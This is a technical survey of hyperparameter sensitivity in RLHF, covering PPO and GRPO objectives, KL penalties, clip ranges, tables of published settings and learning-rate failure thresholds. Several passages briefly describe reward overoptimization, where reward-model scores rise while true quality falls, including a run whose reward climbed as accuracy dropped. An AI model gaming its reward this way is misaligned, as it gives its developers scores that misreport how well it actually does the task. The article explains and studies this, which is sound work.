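# Hyperparameter sensitivity and tuning practice in RLHF

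## What an RLHF training run does and which settings it has

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well with that second model. In a newer, related method, a program that checks answers replaces the second model. Before a run starts, an engineer chooses its hyperparameters, or settings, which are a handful of numbers that training does not adjust, such as how large each step is, how far the model may move from its starting point, and how many responses to sample. A poor choice can leave the model little changed or produce one that scores highly but writes badly.

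### The stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-stage pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learned by next-token prediction to imitate example answers written by contractors, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and another language model, the reward model, learned to give each response a single score. The difference between two scores equals the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, so a response that scores 1 point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, which used no new human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

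In that last stage the language model goes by the name of the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is the next token. A frozen copy of the supervised model stays in memory as the reference model. Training then runs as a loop:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more responses to each. These responses are rollouts. The program records the probability that the policy gave to every token.
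2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The program converts scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a response or token did than some baseline expectation.
4. The optimizer takes one or more steps on the policy's weights, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowering the rest.
5. The program throws the rollouts away and samples new ones from the changed policy.

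*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) is an open reproduction of OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts. Training used a million responses in batches of 512, or roughly 1,950 iterations of the training loop, with four passes over each batch.

### The objective

What the loop tries to maximize is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

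$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's responses. It is measured in nats, and one nat means that the policy's typical response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start of training.

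The KL coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, one extra point of reward offsets 20 nats of divergence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of answering, and it keeps the responses similar to the text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. When the responses no longer resemble that text, the score can rise while true quality falls, which is usually called overoptimization.

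### The update: PPO and GRPO

Early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling is expensive, so one would like to take several optimizer steps on each batch. But the batch came from the old policy, and repeated steps on it tend to produce destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks an importance ratio for each token, $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximizes

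$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$; for a negative one, once it drops below $1-\varepsilon$. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full loss in place, so the correction still happens.

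PPO computes advantages using a value model, which learns to predict at each token how much reward the response will earn. This model is usually about as large as the policy. Training has to coordinate four models (the policy, value model, reward model and reference model), which Zheng and colleagues gave as one reason PPO is hard to run at scale.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

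$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one response in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6 each. Some versions subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, whereas PPO pipelines commonly subtract it from the reward at each token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO keeps one fewer model in memory but needs many more samples per prompt.

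### Two limits that are easy to confuse

The clip range and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, and they are often confused. The clip range restrains a single update. It applies to the importance ratio, which compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes at every iteration. The KL penalty restrains total drift over the run because it compares the policy with the reference model, which normally stays fixed.

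Suppose each iteration makes some token 20% more likely, which a clip range of 0.2 allows. After ten iterations, the token is about six times as likely as at the start ($1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$), but the clip has never taken effect, and only the KL term reflects the total change.

The summarization runs of Huang and colleagues show the same thing at full scale. All used a clip range of 0.2 and β = 0.05, yet two of the runs with a 1-billion-parameter model drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. The KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so both runs did well on the training objective. However, GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the output had no spaces between words.

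Neither the KL penalty nor clipping strictly limits how far the policy can move. The optimizer can accept a larger KL penalty in exchange for more reward, and clipping, according to Schulman and colleagues, only removes the incentive to move a probability ratio further. Every ratio equals 1 on the first step after sampling, so clipping has no effect until the second step on the same batch. DeepSeekMath's GRPO run made a single update per batch, which suggests that the clip range had almost no effect there and that the learning rate alone set the size of each update.

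Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty with a coefficient called β, but their penalty is on distance from the previous policy, so it serves the same purpose as the clip range. Zheng and colleagues write the KL coefficient as η, which elsewhere usually means the learning rate.

### Reward models and verifiable rewards

In many newer runs, a program computes the score by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running unit tests on generated code. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about such runs on one or a few GPUs, distinguishes between scoring by a learned judge and scoring by a program.

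The source of the reward and the update rule are separate choices. GRPO can use reward models as well as the verifiable rewards people often associate with it. DeepSeekMath ran it with reward models, though these were trained on labels from an answer check, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) applies it to human preferences. Anyone citing a finding about GRPO should therefore note which reward the run used.

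A reward model is only an approximation, and it gets worse the further the policy drifts. A correct answer to a sum stays correct however much the policy changes, so the case for a KL penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) treats the penalty as optional. Program-based rewards are imperfect too, and Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. All-or-nothing rewards also create a problem specific to GRPO. When every response in a group fails, or every one succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

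### The settings

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a table of typical hyperparameter ranges that is a reasonable first guide to orders of magnitude, though individual pipelines use values outside these ranges.

- The learning rate (η) is the size of each optimizer step on the policy's weights. In the guide it runs from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, and the default is forty times smaller than the one for supervised fine-tuning.
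- The KL coefficient (β) is the price of drift from the reference model. The guide has 0.01 to 0.2. Two recent GRPO configurations, in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), and *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), use 0.001. Since β converts nats into reward points, the same number means different things with differently scaled rewards.
- The clip range (ε) is how far the importance ratio may move from 1 before the objective stops rewarding further movement. It is nearly always close to 0.2, sometimes with a slightly higher upper limit.
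- Batch size is the amount of data behind each round of updates, usually a few hundred to a couple of thousand responses. Some pipelines count prompts and others count responses: 256 prompts with eight responses each is 2,048 rollouts.
- Group size ($G$) applies to GRPO and is the number of responses per prompt. The guide gives 4 to 64, and 8 is a common choice. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the trade-off: a larger group gives a steadier average and costs more computation per step.
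- The number of passes over each batch decides how much use the optimizer makes of a set of rollouts before sampling again. One to four is typical.
- Maximum response length is the point at which the program cuts a response off. It varies widely with the task, from 53 tokens for Huang and colleagues' summaries to 1,024 in DeepSeekMath and 4,096 in some reasoning runs. In the summarization work, a summary that had not ended by the limit received a fixed score of −1.
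- Sampling temperature controls how random the rollouts are. Lower values concentrate the samples on the likeliest tokens, and the guide's range is 0.6 to 1.0.

Runs that use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, also need a rank for those matrices, typically 8 to 128. Every run has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Because no seed is expected to be better than another, the spread in results between runs that differ only in seed is due to chance. A difference in results between two learning rates is meaningful only if it exceeds that spread.

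These settings interact. The learning rate, the number of passes and the clip range all affect how far one iteration moves the policy, and *Comparative Analysis* suggests that a larger KL coefficient can offset the noise of a small group. Results from varying one setting at a time may therefore not hold when the other settings have different values.

### What sensitivity means

A run is sensitive to a setting when the final result changes a lot over the plausible range of that setting. To measure this, researchers run a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in chosen settings, and plot the result against the setting's value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a curve that is flat over a wide range as a sign of insensitivity and a large change within a narrow region as a sign of sensitivity. It also cautions that testing too few values can make a curve look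 more jagged than it is.

How sensitive a method appears to be to a setting depends heavily on the range of values tested. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO clip ranges on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, while a run with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39. In that experiment, PPO was only mildly sensitive to changes in the clip range between 0.1 and 0.3, but extremely sensitive to removing clipping.

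*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) gives a narrower, formal definition of sensitivity. It is an algorithm's average score when its settings are tuned separately for each task, minus the average score of the best single configuration used on all of them. Among 625 PPO configurations tested on simulated robots, one that scored near the top on a running task did poorly on a swimming task. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), also from outside language models, reports that a few settings account for most of the sensitivity. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but a different setting mattered most on several robot-control tasks, so tuning only the learning rate may not be enough.

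The final result of an RLHF run has to be judged by some measure of quality other than the training reward. Zheng and colleagues watched reward rise and training loss converge in plain PPO runs, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the responses.

Reinforcement learning ought to be more sensitive than supervised training, mainly because the policy generates its own training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the next batch of human-written examples helps correct a bad step, but in reinforcement learning the damaged policy generates the next batch. If it has begun to ramble, the advantages compare rambling answers with each other, and there may be no good answer to reinforce. Zheng and colleagues describe how one oversized step can collapse performance in this way. Training on the policy's own samples can also help. In DeepSeekMath's experiments, training on correct answers sampled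 from the current policy did about as well at first as training on those sampled from the initial model, and clearly better later.

The reward is one number for a whole response, so estimates of how much each token contributed to it are noisy, which makes training more sensitive to its settings. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) argues that GRPO can be more sensitive than PPO to reward scaling, clipping, the KL coefficient and group size because it has no value model to steady these estimates.

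All this is reasoned from how training works, and it is easy to overstate. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at three model sizes, without a sweep. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released for the same task. The runs that failed were at the smallest size.

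## Settings reported by published pipelines, 2019 to 2026

Papers on RLHF usually list their settings in an appendix, and later projects often start from those settings. Three of the most copied lists come from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a requested style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the Reddit task. The third paper, on InstructGPT, followed in 2022. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. The reports on two Chinese model families, *Baichuan 2* (2023) and *Qwen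 Technical Report* (2023), each give their PPO settings in a paragraph or two.

The other lists come from research projects. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulates human preferences so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) applies PPO to reasoning, and *Echo Chamber* (2025) runs both PPO and GRPO on problems with checkable answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on short text-generation tasks. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a replacement for PPO's clipped objective. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains policies with fewer than half a billion parameters, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) includes a PPO run on Anthropic's preference data.

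A dash in the table means that the passage or appendix listing a paper's settings gives no value. All rows use PPO unless the first column lists another algorithm. "Batch" is the number of responses or prompts per iteration, whichever the paper reports.

| Pipeline | Learning rate | Batch | Passes | β | ε | Longest response (tokens) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (774M) | $1.41\times10^{-5}$ style, $7.07\times10^{-6}$ summaries | 1,024 style, 512 summaries | 4 | 0.03 or 0.1 fixed, or adapted to 6 or 10 nats | "default" | 24 style, 75 summaries | 0.5 or 0.7 |
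| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (1.3B, 6.7B) | $1.5\times10^{-5}$, $7\times10^{-6}$ | 512, 256 | 4 | 0.05 fixed | – | 48 | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (1.3B, 6B, 175B) | – | 512 | 1 | 0.02 fixed | 0.2 | about 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 (up to 52B) | 0.01 × pretraining rate | – | 4 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 128 | – |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | $10^{-5}$, falling to 0 | 512 | 2 | 0.02 or 0.002, tuned | – | – | – |
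| *Baichuan 2*, 2023 (7B, 13B) | $5\times10^{-6}$ | – | – | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 0.1 | – | – |
| *Qwen Technical Report*, 2023 | $10^{-6}$ | 2 per prompt | – | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 (1B, 2.8B, 6.9B) | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 512 | 4 | 0.05 fixed | 0.2 | 53 | 0.7 |
| *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, 2025 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 512 | 1 | 0.05 at the start | 0.2 | – | – |
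| *Echo Chamber*, 2025 (PPO and GRPO) | $10^{-6}$ | 64, 8 per prompt | "epochs: 10" | 0.001; also 0 and 0.01 | – | 1,024 | 0.7 |
| *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, 2025 | $1.41\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 4 | from 0.2, adapted to 6 nats | – | – | – |
| *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026 (8B, clip-free loss) | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 512, 2 per prompt | – | 0.0001 or 0 | none | 1,024 | – |
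| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, 2026 (70M to 410M) | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 32 | – | adapted to 6 nats | 0.2 | – | – |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026 | $10^{-6}$ | 256 | – | 0.001 fixed | 0.2 | 256 | – |

### What the lists leave out

All fourteen lists cover β in some form, but only four give a temperature and only seven give a number for the clip range. Other papers can fill some of the gaps. Huang and colleagues write that their setup closely follows Stiennon and colleagues' apart from the learning rate, and they list ε = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.7, so the 2020 run probably used both values. The 48-token limit in the table also comes from their reconstruction of the original code.

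Other missing settings are harder to recover. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* leaves every unlisted setting at the default of Hugging Face's PPO software, so a reader needs the right version of that software to find the clip range. *Qwen Technical Report* gives a clip value of 0.15, but it applies to the value model's loss, not to ε.

Bai and colleagues give the learning rate only as one hundredth of the pretraining rate. Stiennon and colleagues' appendix lists pretraining rates from $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$ for models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. If Anthropic's pretraining rates were similar, its policy learning rate was about $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. This guess would put Anthropic's 2022 learning rate close to values common now and well below OpenAI's in 2020.

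### What moved and what people copied

Among policies of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, the learning rate fell fourteenfold, from $7\times10^{-6}$ for Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 to $5\times10^{-6}$ for *Baichuan 2*, $3\times10^{-6}$ for Huang and colleagues and $5\times10^{-7}$ in the 2026 run without clipping. The runs with small models do not show this decline. The tasks changed too, from short summaries to replies of up to 1,024 tokens, so the decline does not show that lower rates are better. Different schedules also make the rates harder to compare. Stiennon and colleagues' rate decayed linearly, so if it reached zero, its average was about $3.5\times10^{-6}$, which is lower than *Baichuan 2*'s constant rate.

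Runs have also become shorter. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses, Stiennon and colleagues on 1 million and InstructGPT on 256,000. *AlpacaFarm* used about 200,000 (390 steps of 512), and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* used roughly 107,000 (about 420 updates of 256). A short run at a low learning rate gives the policy less opportunity to drift, which may be part of the reason that a small β is enough in recent runs.

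The number of passes over each batch seems to have dropped from four to one or two, but the number of optimizer steps per batch has hardly changed:

- Ziegler and colleagues and Huang and colleagues made four passes and treated the whole batch as one minibatch, which gives four steps.
- InstructGPT made one pass but split its 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64, which gives eight.
- *AlpacaFarm* made two passes with minibatches of 256, which gives four.
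- *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* made one pass over 512 responses with a training batch of 128, which gives four if the training batch is the minibatch.

One pass in InstructGPT took twice as many steps as four passes in the summarization work. All of these runs took enough steps per batch for clipping to have an effect.

β has fallen as well, though less steadily. In 2019 it was 0.03 or 0.1 where Ziegler and colleagues fixed it, and several runs from 2025 and 2026 use 0.001 or less. But Bai and colleagues were already at 0.001 in 2022, and *Baichuan 2* started at 0.2 a year later.

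Some papers have reused hyperparameter values from earlier work unchanged. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* uses the same learning rate, $1.41\times10^{-5}$, that Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks six years earlier, but with a batch one eighth the size. The value is $\sqrt{2}\times10^{-5}$, rounded, which two groups are unlikely to have chosen independently.

The 6-nat target also dates from 2019. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they used a controller that raises β when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when it is below. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adopted the same formula, citing their paper, and two of the later lists in the table use the 6-nat target. In 2019 that target applied to continuations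 of 24 tokens, or 0.25 nats per token. The same target is much stricter for a 128-token reply, allowing only about 0.05 nats per token.

Copying the target also does little if the rest of the controller changes. With Ziegler and colleagues' constants, β can move by up to 2% per iteration, and their style tasks run for about 1,950 iterations. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* sets the corresponding constant to 0.0128 instead of 0.1. If the formula is otherwise the same and updates once per iteration, β could move by at most 0.26% per iteration. Starting from 0.2, it would stay between about 0.12 and 0.33 over the 194 iterations of the film-review task, whatever the policy did, so the run would be close to one with a fixed β.

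*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) cites the InstructGPT paper for β = 0.02 and for learning rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the policy and $9\times10^{-6}$ for the value model. But InstructGPT's description of its RLHF stage gives both as value-model rates, $9\times10^{-6}$ with the two smaller policies and $5\times10^{-6}$ with the largest, so the cited policy rate seems to be a misattributed value-model rate. The β was also taken out of context, because the main InstructGPT models had a second restraint, ordinary pretraining updates mixed into the reinforcement learning.

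### Was a clip range of 0.2 ever tuned?

The clipping parameter value ε = 0.2 goes back to the original PPO paper (Schulman et al.), which introduces ε with the words "say, ε = 0.2". In the paper's sweep on robotics tasks, 0.2 scored higher than 0.1 and 0.3, and the paper kept it when comparing PPO with other algorithms on similar tasks. Each score in the sweep averaged 21 runs, three seeds on each of seven tasks, and the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The sweep did not include language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens.

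Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to language models using an existing implementation. They report "default values for the other parameters" and do not mention the clipping parameter ε. InstructGPT lists an ε of 0.2 without comment, and Huang and colleagues also used 0.2 when they reproduced the summarization setup. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* used the same hyperparameter values for every model it trained.

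Bai and colleagues may be an exception. They report ε = 0.2 among the values they settled on after a variety of hyperparameter scans, but do not say whether those scans included ε. *Baichuan 2* is the only entry in the table with a different value, 0.1, and it does not explain the change.

Six of the seven lists that give a clip range use 0.2, but no pipeline in the table reports a comparison of clip ranges alongside its settings. The value was tuned once, coarsely, on small robot-control networks, and as far as these lists show, language-model training inherited it. It may still be a good value, but the six lists are not independent evidence for it.

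### How developers chose their values

A published setting mainly shows that a run using it turned out well enough to publish. Developers vary widely in how hard they searched for better settings, and few say much about that search.

Stiennon and colleagues describe all three stages of their pipeline. They swept at least seven learning rates for both supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, and also tried between three and ten seeds for the reward model. They chose the PPO learning rates through "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". Reinforcement learning was thus the least tuned stage, although it ought to be the most sensitive. The likely reason is the compute required, since reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Huang and colleagues describe the original project as having run sweeps for all three stages,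 which is more than the project's appendix reports for PPO.

In their limitations section, Bai and colleagues call their scans "rudimentary", mention stability problems, and expect that they could do better with more experience. InstructGPT's tuning was more extensive and included sweeps of β and several other settings.

Developers who tune may not be looking for the best final model. *AlpacaFarm* tuned for training that was stable and fast enough to fit a tight compute budget, and performance typically peaked very early in its runs. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports a minimal search and, unusually, plots its results for both β and the learning rate. It chose β values of 0.02 and 0.03 because they showed some improvement on the gold reward model, which stands in for true preferences, and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ because it "displayed some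 learning in the initial training steps". This tests whether a setting works at all, so a value that passes could still be far from the best one.

Many projects use their training library's default settings, but the settings described as "default" can differ even within one library. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* uses OpenRLHF, an open-source training library, with default settings for everything except the policy loss. *Echo Chamber* also uses OpenRLHF and calls its configuration a default. The first has a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a β of 0.0001 or zero, while the second has a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a β of 0.001.

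### Why the same number can mean different things

β is the hardest setting to compare, because reward models do not share a scale. *AlpacaFarm* has the clearest evidence. Its developers tuned β separately for human and for simulated preferences and ended up with 0.02 and 0.002. The training code was the same, and the best value still differed by a factor of ten. They note that a suitable β depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops.

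Some of the apparent differences in β shrink after accounting for reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to a standard deviation of 1, so at β = 0.03 a one-standard-deviation gain in reward offsets the penalty for 33 nats of drift. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05, but their reward models' scores had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 at the three model sizes, so the same gain offset about 33, 27 and 38 nats. The two Reddit summarization setups were therefore roughly equally permissive despite the different β, though the comparison is inexact because the two groups probably measured the spread on different text. Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter run also had about 40% more room to drift per standard deviation of reward than their 2.8-billion one, even though both used the same β.

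Several other pipelines rescale the reward during training. *Qwen Technical Report* normalizes it by a running mean, and *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* normalizes it and clips it to [−10, 10]. A reader cannot put these pipelines' β values on a common scale without knowing the spread of the original rewards.

The right β also depends on the algorithm, so a value tuned for PPO is little help in choosing one for GRPO, and vice versa. *Echo Chamber* lists a β of 0.001 for both, although the penalty is applied to the reward in PPO and is part of the loss in GRPO. Multiplying every reward by ten would cut the penalty's weight relative to the reward to a tenth under PPO. It would change nothing under GRPO with standardized advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the reward before the penalty is added.

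Reported batch sizes can also be ambiguous. *Echo Chamber* lists a rollout batch of 64, a training batch of 64 and eight samples per prompt. If the rollout batch counts prompts, each iteration produces 512 responses and a single pass takes eight optimizer steps. If it counts responses, a single pass takes one step, and clipping would have no effect during that pass. The paper also lists "epochs: 10", which could mean passes over each batch or over the whole set of problems.

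"Episode" also means different things in different papers. In OpenAI's papers, an episode is one response. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* reports training for 200 PPO episodes with a rollout batch of 512. Since 200 responses would not fill one batch, an episode must be something larger there.

Reported temperatures can also be misleading. Ziegler and colleagues divided the initial model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, by 0.7 or 0.5 and then sampled from the altered model at a temperature of 1. This also sharpened the reference model, so the KL penalty measured drift from the sharpened version. Someone who sets the sampling temperature to 0.7 but leaves the reference model unchanged gets a different run.

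## Learning rate

The learning rates in the published lists run from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $1.41\times10^{-5}$, a factor of about 70. They are easier to compare than values of β because they barely depend on the scale of the reward. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step whether the gradient is large or small. If the loss has no other term, multiplying every advantage by ten leaves the steps almost unchanged. The size of the steps is much easier to predict than their effect on what the model writes.

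### How a run breaks, and what caution costs

For small steps, the KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it grows with the square of the step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to that change. Doubling the learning rate roughly quadruples the change in the output distribution, which is one reason a small increase in the rate can ruin a run that would otherwise have been fine.

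The damage then spreads through sampling. Suppose a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and GRPO takes a step that is too large:

1. The step raises the probability of the tokens that did well in the last batch. All contexts share the same weights, so it also shifts probabilities in contexts that the batch never covered.
2. The changed policy samples the next batch, and more of its responses are malformed and score 0.
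3. With fewer correct answers in each group, the advantages rest on fewer examples, and the next step is a worse guess.
4. Eventually every response in most groups fails, and the reward no longer gives the optimizer any direction back.

A KL penalty still exerts a pull at the last stage because it does not depend on the reward.

A learning rate that is too low wastes rollouts. Each iteration needs the same amount of sampling whatever the learning rate, and if successive gradients agree, a tenth of the rate needs about ten times as many iterations to move the weights equally far. Developers usually fix the number of rollouts in advance, so the run ends before the policy has changed much. This failure is harder to notice than a collapse because a flat reward curve could also mean that the task is too hard or that the model has nothing left to learn from it.

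### InstructGPT's scan

The most useful early evidence is in an appendix to the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues scanned learning rates from $2.55\times10^{-6}$ to $2.55\times10^{-5}$, evenly spaced on a log scale, for policies with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. They ran the scan with and without the pretraining updates that InstructGPT mixed into its reinforcement learning, and chose the final models using human ratings of the responses.

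Without the pretraining updates, every run with a learning rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged. The reported rates fit a grid of seven values, each about 1.47 times the one before. If that was the grid, the top three rates diverged, and the stability limit lay between $8.05\times10^{-6}$ and about $1.2\times10^{-5}$. The lowest rate tested was about a third of the highest one that worked, so the scan gives little evidence about rates that are too low.

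For supervised fine-tuning of the same two model sizes, Ouyang and colleagues chose a rate of $9.65\times10^{-6}$ from seven candidates. That is above the limit for plain PPO, though it decayed during training while the PPO rate stayed constant. The gap between a good supervised rate and a PPO rate that ruins training was therefore much smaller in this case than the fortyfold difference between default rates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would suggest.

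The ratings appeared less sensitive to the learning rate when training included pretraining updates, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout and the pretraining gradient multiplied by 27.8. The paper does not explain this, but there are two plausible reasons. Pretraining text does not come from the policy, so its gradient stays sound even when the rollouts go bad. Adam also keeps the size of each step roughly fixed, so a large pretraining gradient reduces the reward's influence on the step. If the second reason is right, mixing in pretraining data partly amounts to lowering the learning rate for the reinforcement-learning part of the loss.

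Because of limited compute, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was tested at only two learning rates, $2.55\times10^{-6}$ and $3.74\times10^{-6}$, both from the safe end of the smaller models' range. Its upper limit on learning rate was therefore not measured. The scan also did not include repeated seeds, so the exact limit is uncertain even for the smaller models.

### A failure threshold in small web agents

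GRPO with a verifiable reward has a similar threshold in at least one setting. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* trained Qwen3-VL, which reads text and images, to operate small web pages from the MiniWoB benchmark by clicking, typing and selecting. The main experiments used the 4-billion-parameter version and gave it each page as text. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

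Training started from a supervised model that completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes (11 tasks with five seeds each). A grid of 18 runs varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient, the seed, the starting model and the clip range. Testing used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

Raising the learning rate seriously hurt performance, while changing the clip range or the starting model changed success by at most two points. No run reliably beat the supervised model. The best gained 3.6 points, but the confidence interval reached zero. A borderline winner averaged 49.7% across six training seeds.

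The table gives the percentage of test episodes completed after GRPO without a KL penalty. It also includes follow-up runs that used screenshots, an 8-billion-parameter model and a different set of tasks.

| Model and input | Before GRPO | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, page text | 49.1 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| 4B, screenshots | 63.6 | 67.3 | – | 70.9 | 52.7 |
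| 8B, page text | 47.3 | 52.7 | – | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| 8B, screenshots | 63.6 | 72.7 | – | 45.5 | 38.2 |
| 4B, page text, ten other tasks (two seeds) | 20.0 | 32.0, 38.0 | 34.0, 42.0 | 14.0, 38.0 | – |

In the first row, the second-to-last column pools three runs and the last column pools two. The 8B text row gives the best run at $3\times10^{-6}$ and a single seed at $10^{-5}$.

For the 4B model reading text, the threshold lies between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. At $10^{-5}$ the model lost about 15 points, with an interval of 9.5 to 20.9, and at $2\times10^{-5}$ it failed every episode. Both failures came from invalid actions, which ended 63% of episodes at $10^{-5}$ and 98% at $2\times10^{-5}$. Stopping early would have avoided the damage but gained little. A run at $10^{-5}$ was at about 51% after its first round of training, which was not reliably better than the supervised model, and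 later fell to between 35% and 40%.

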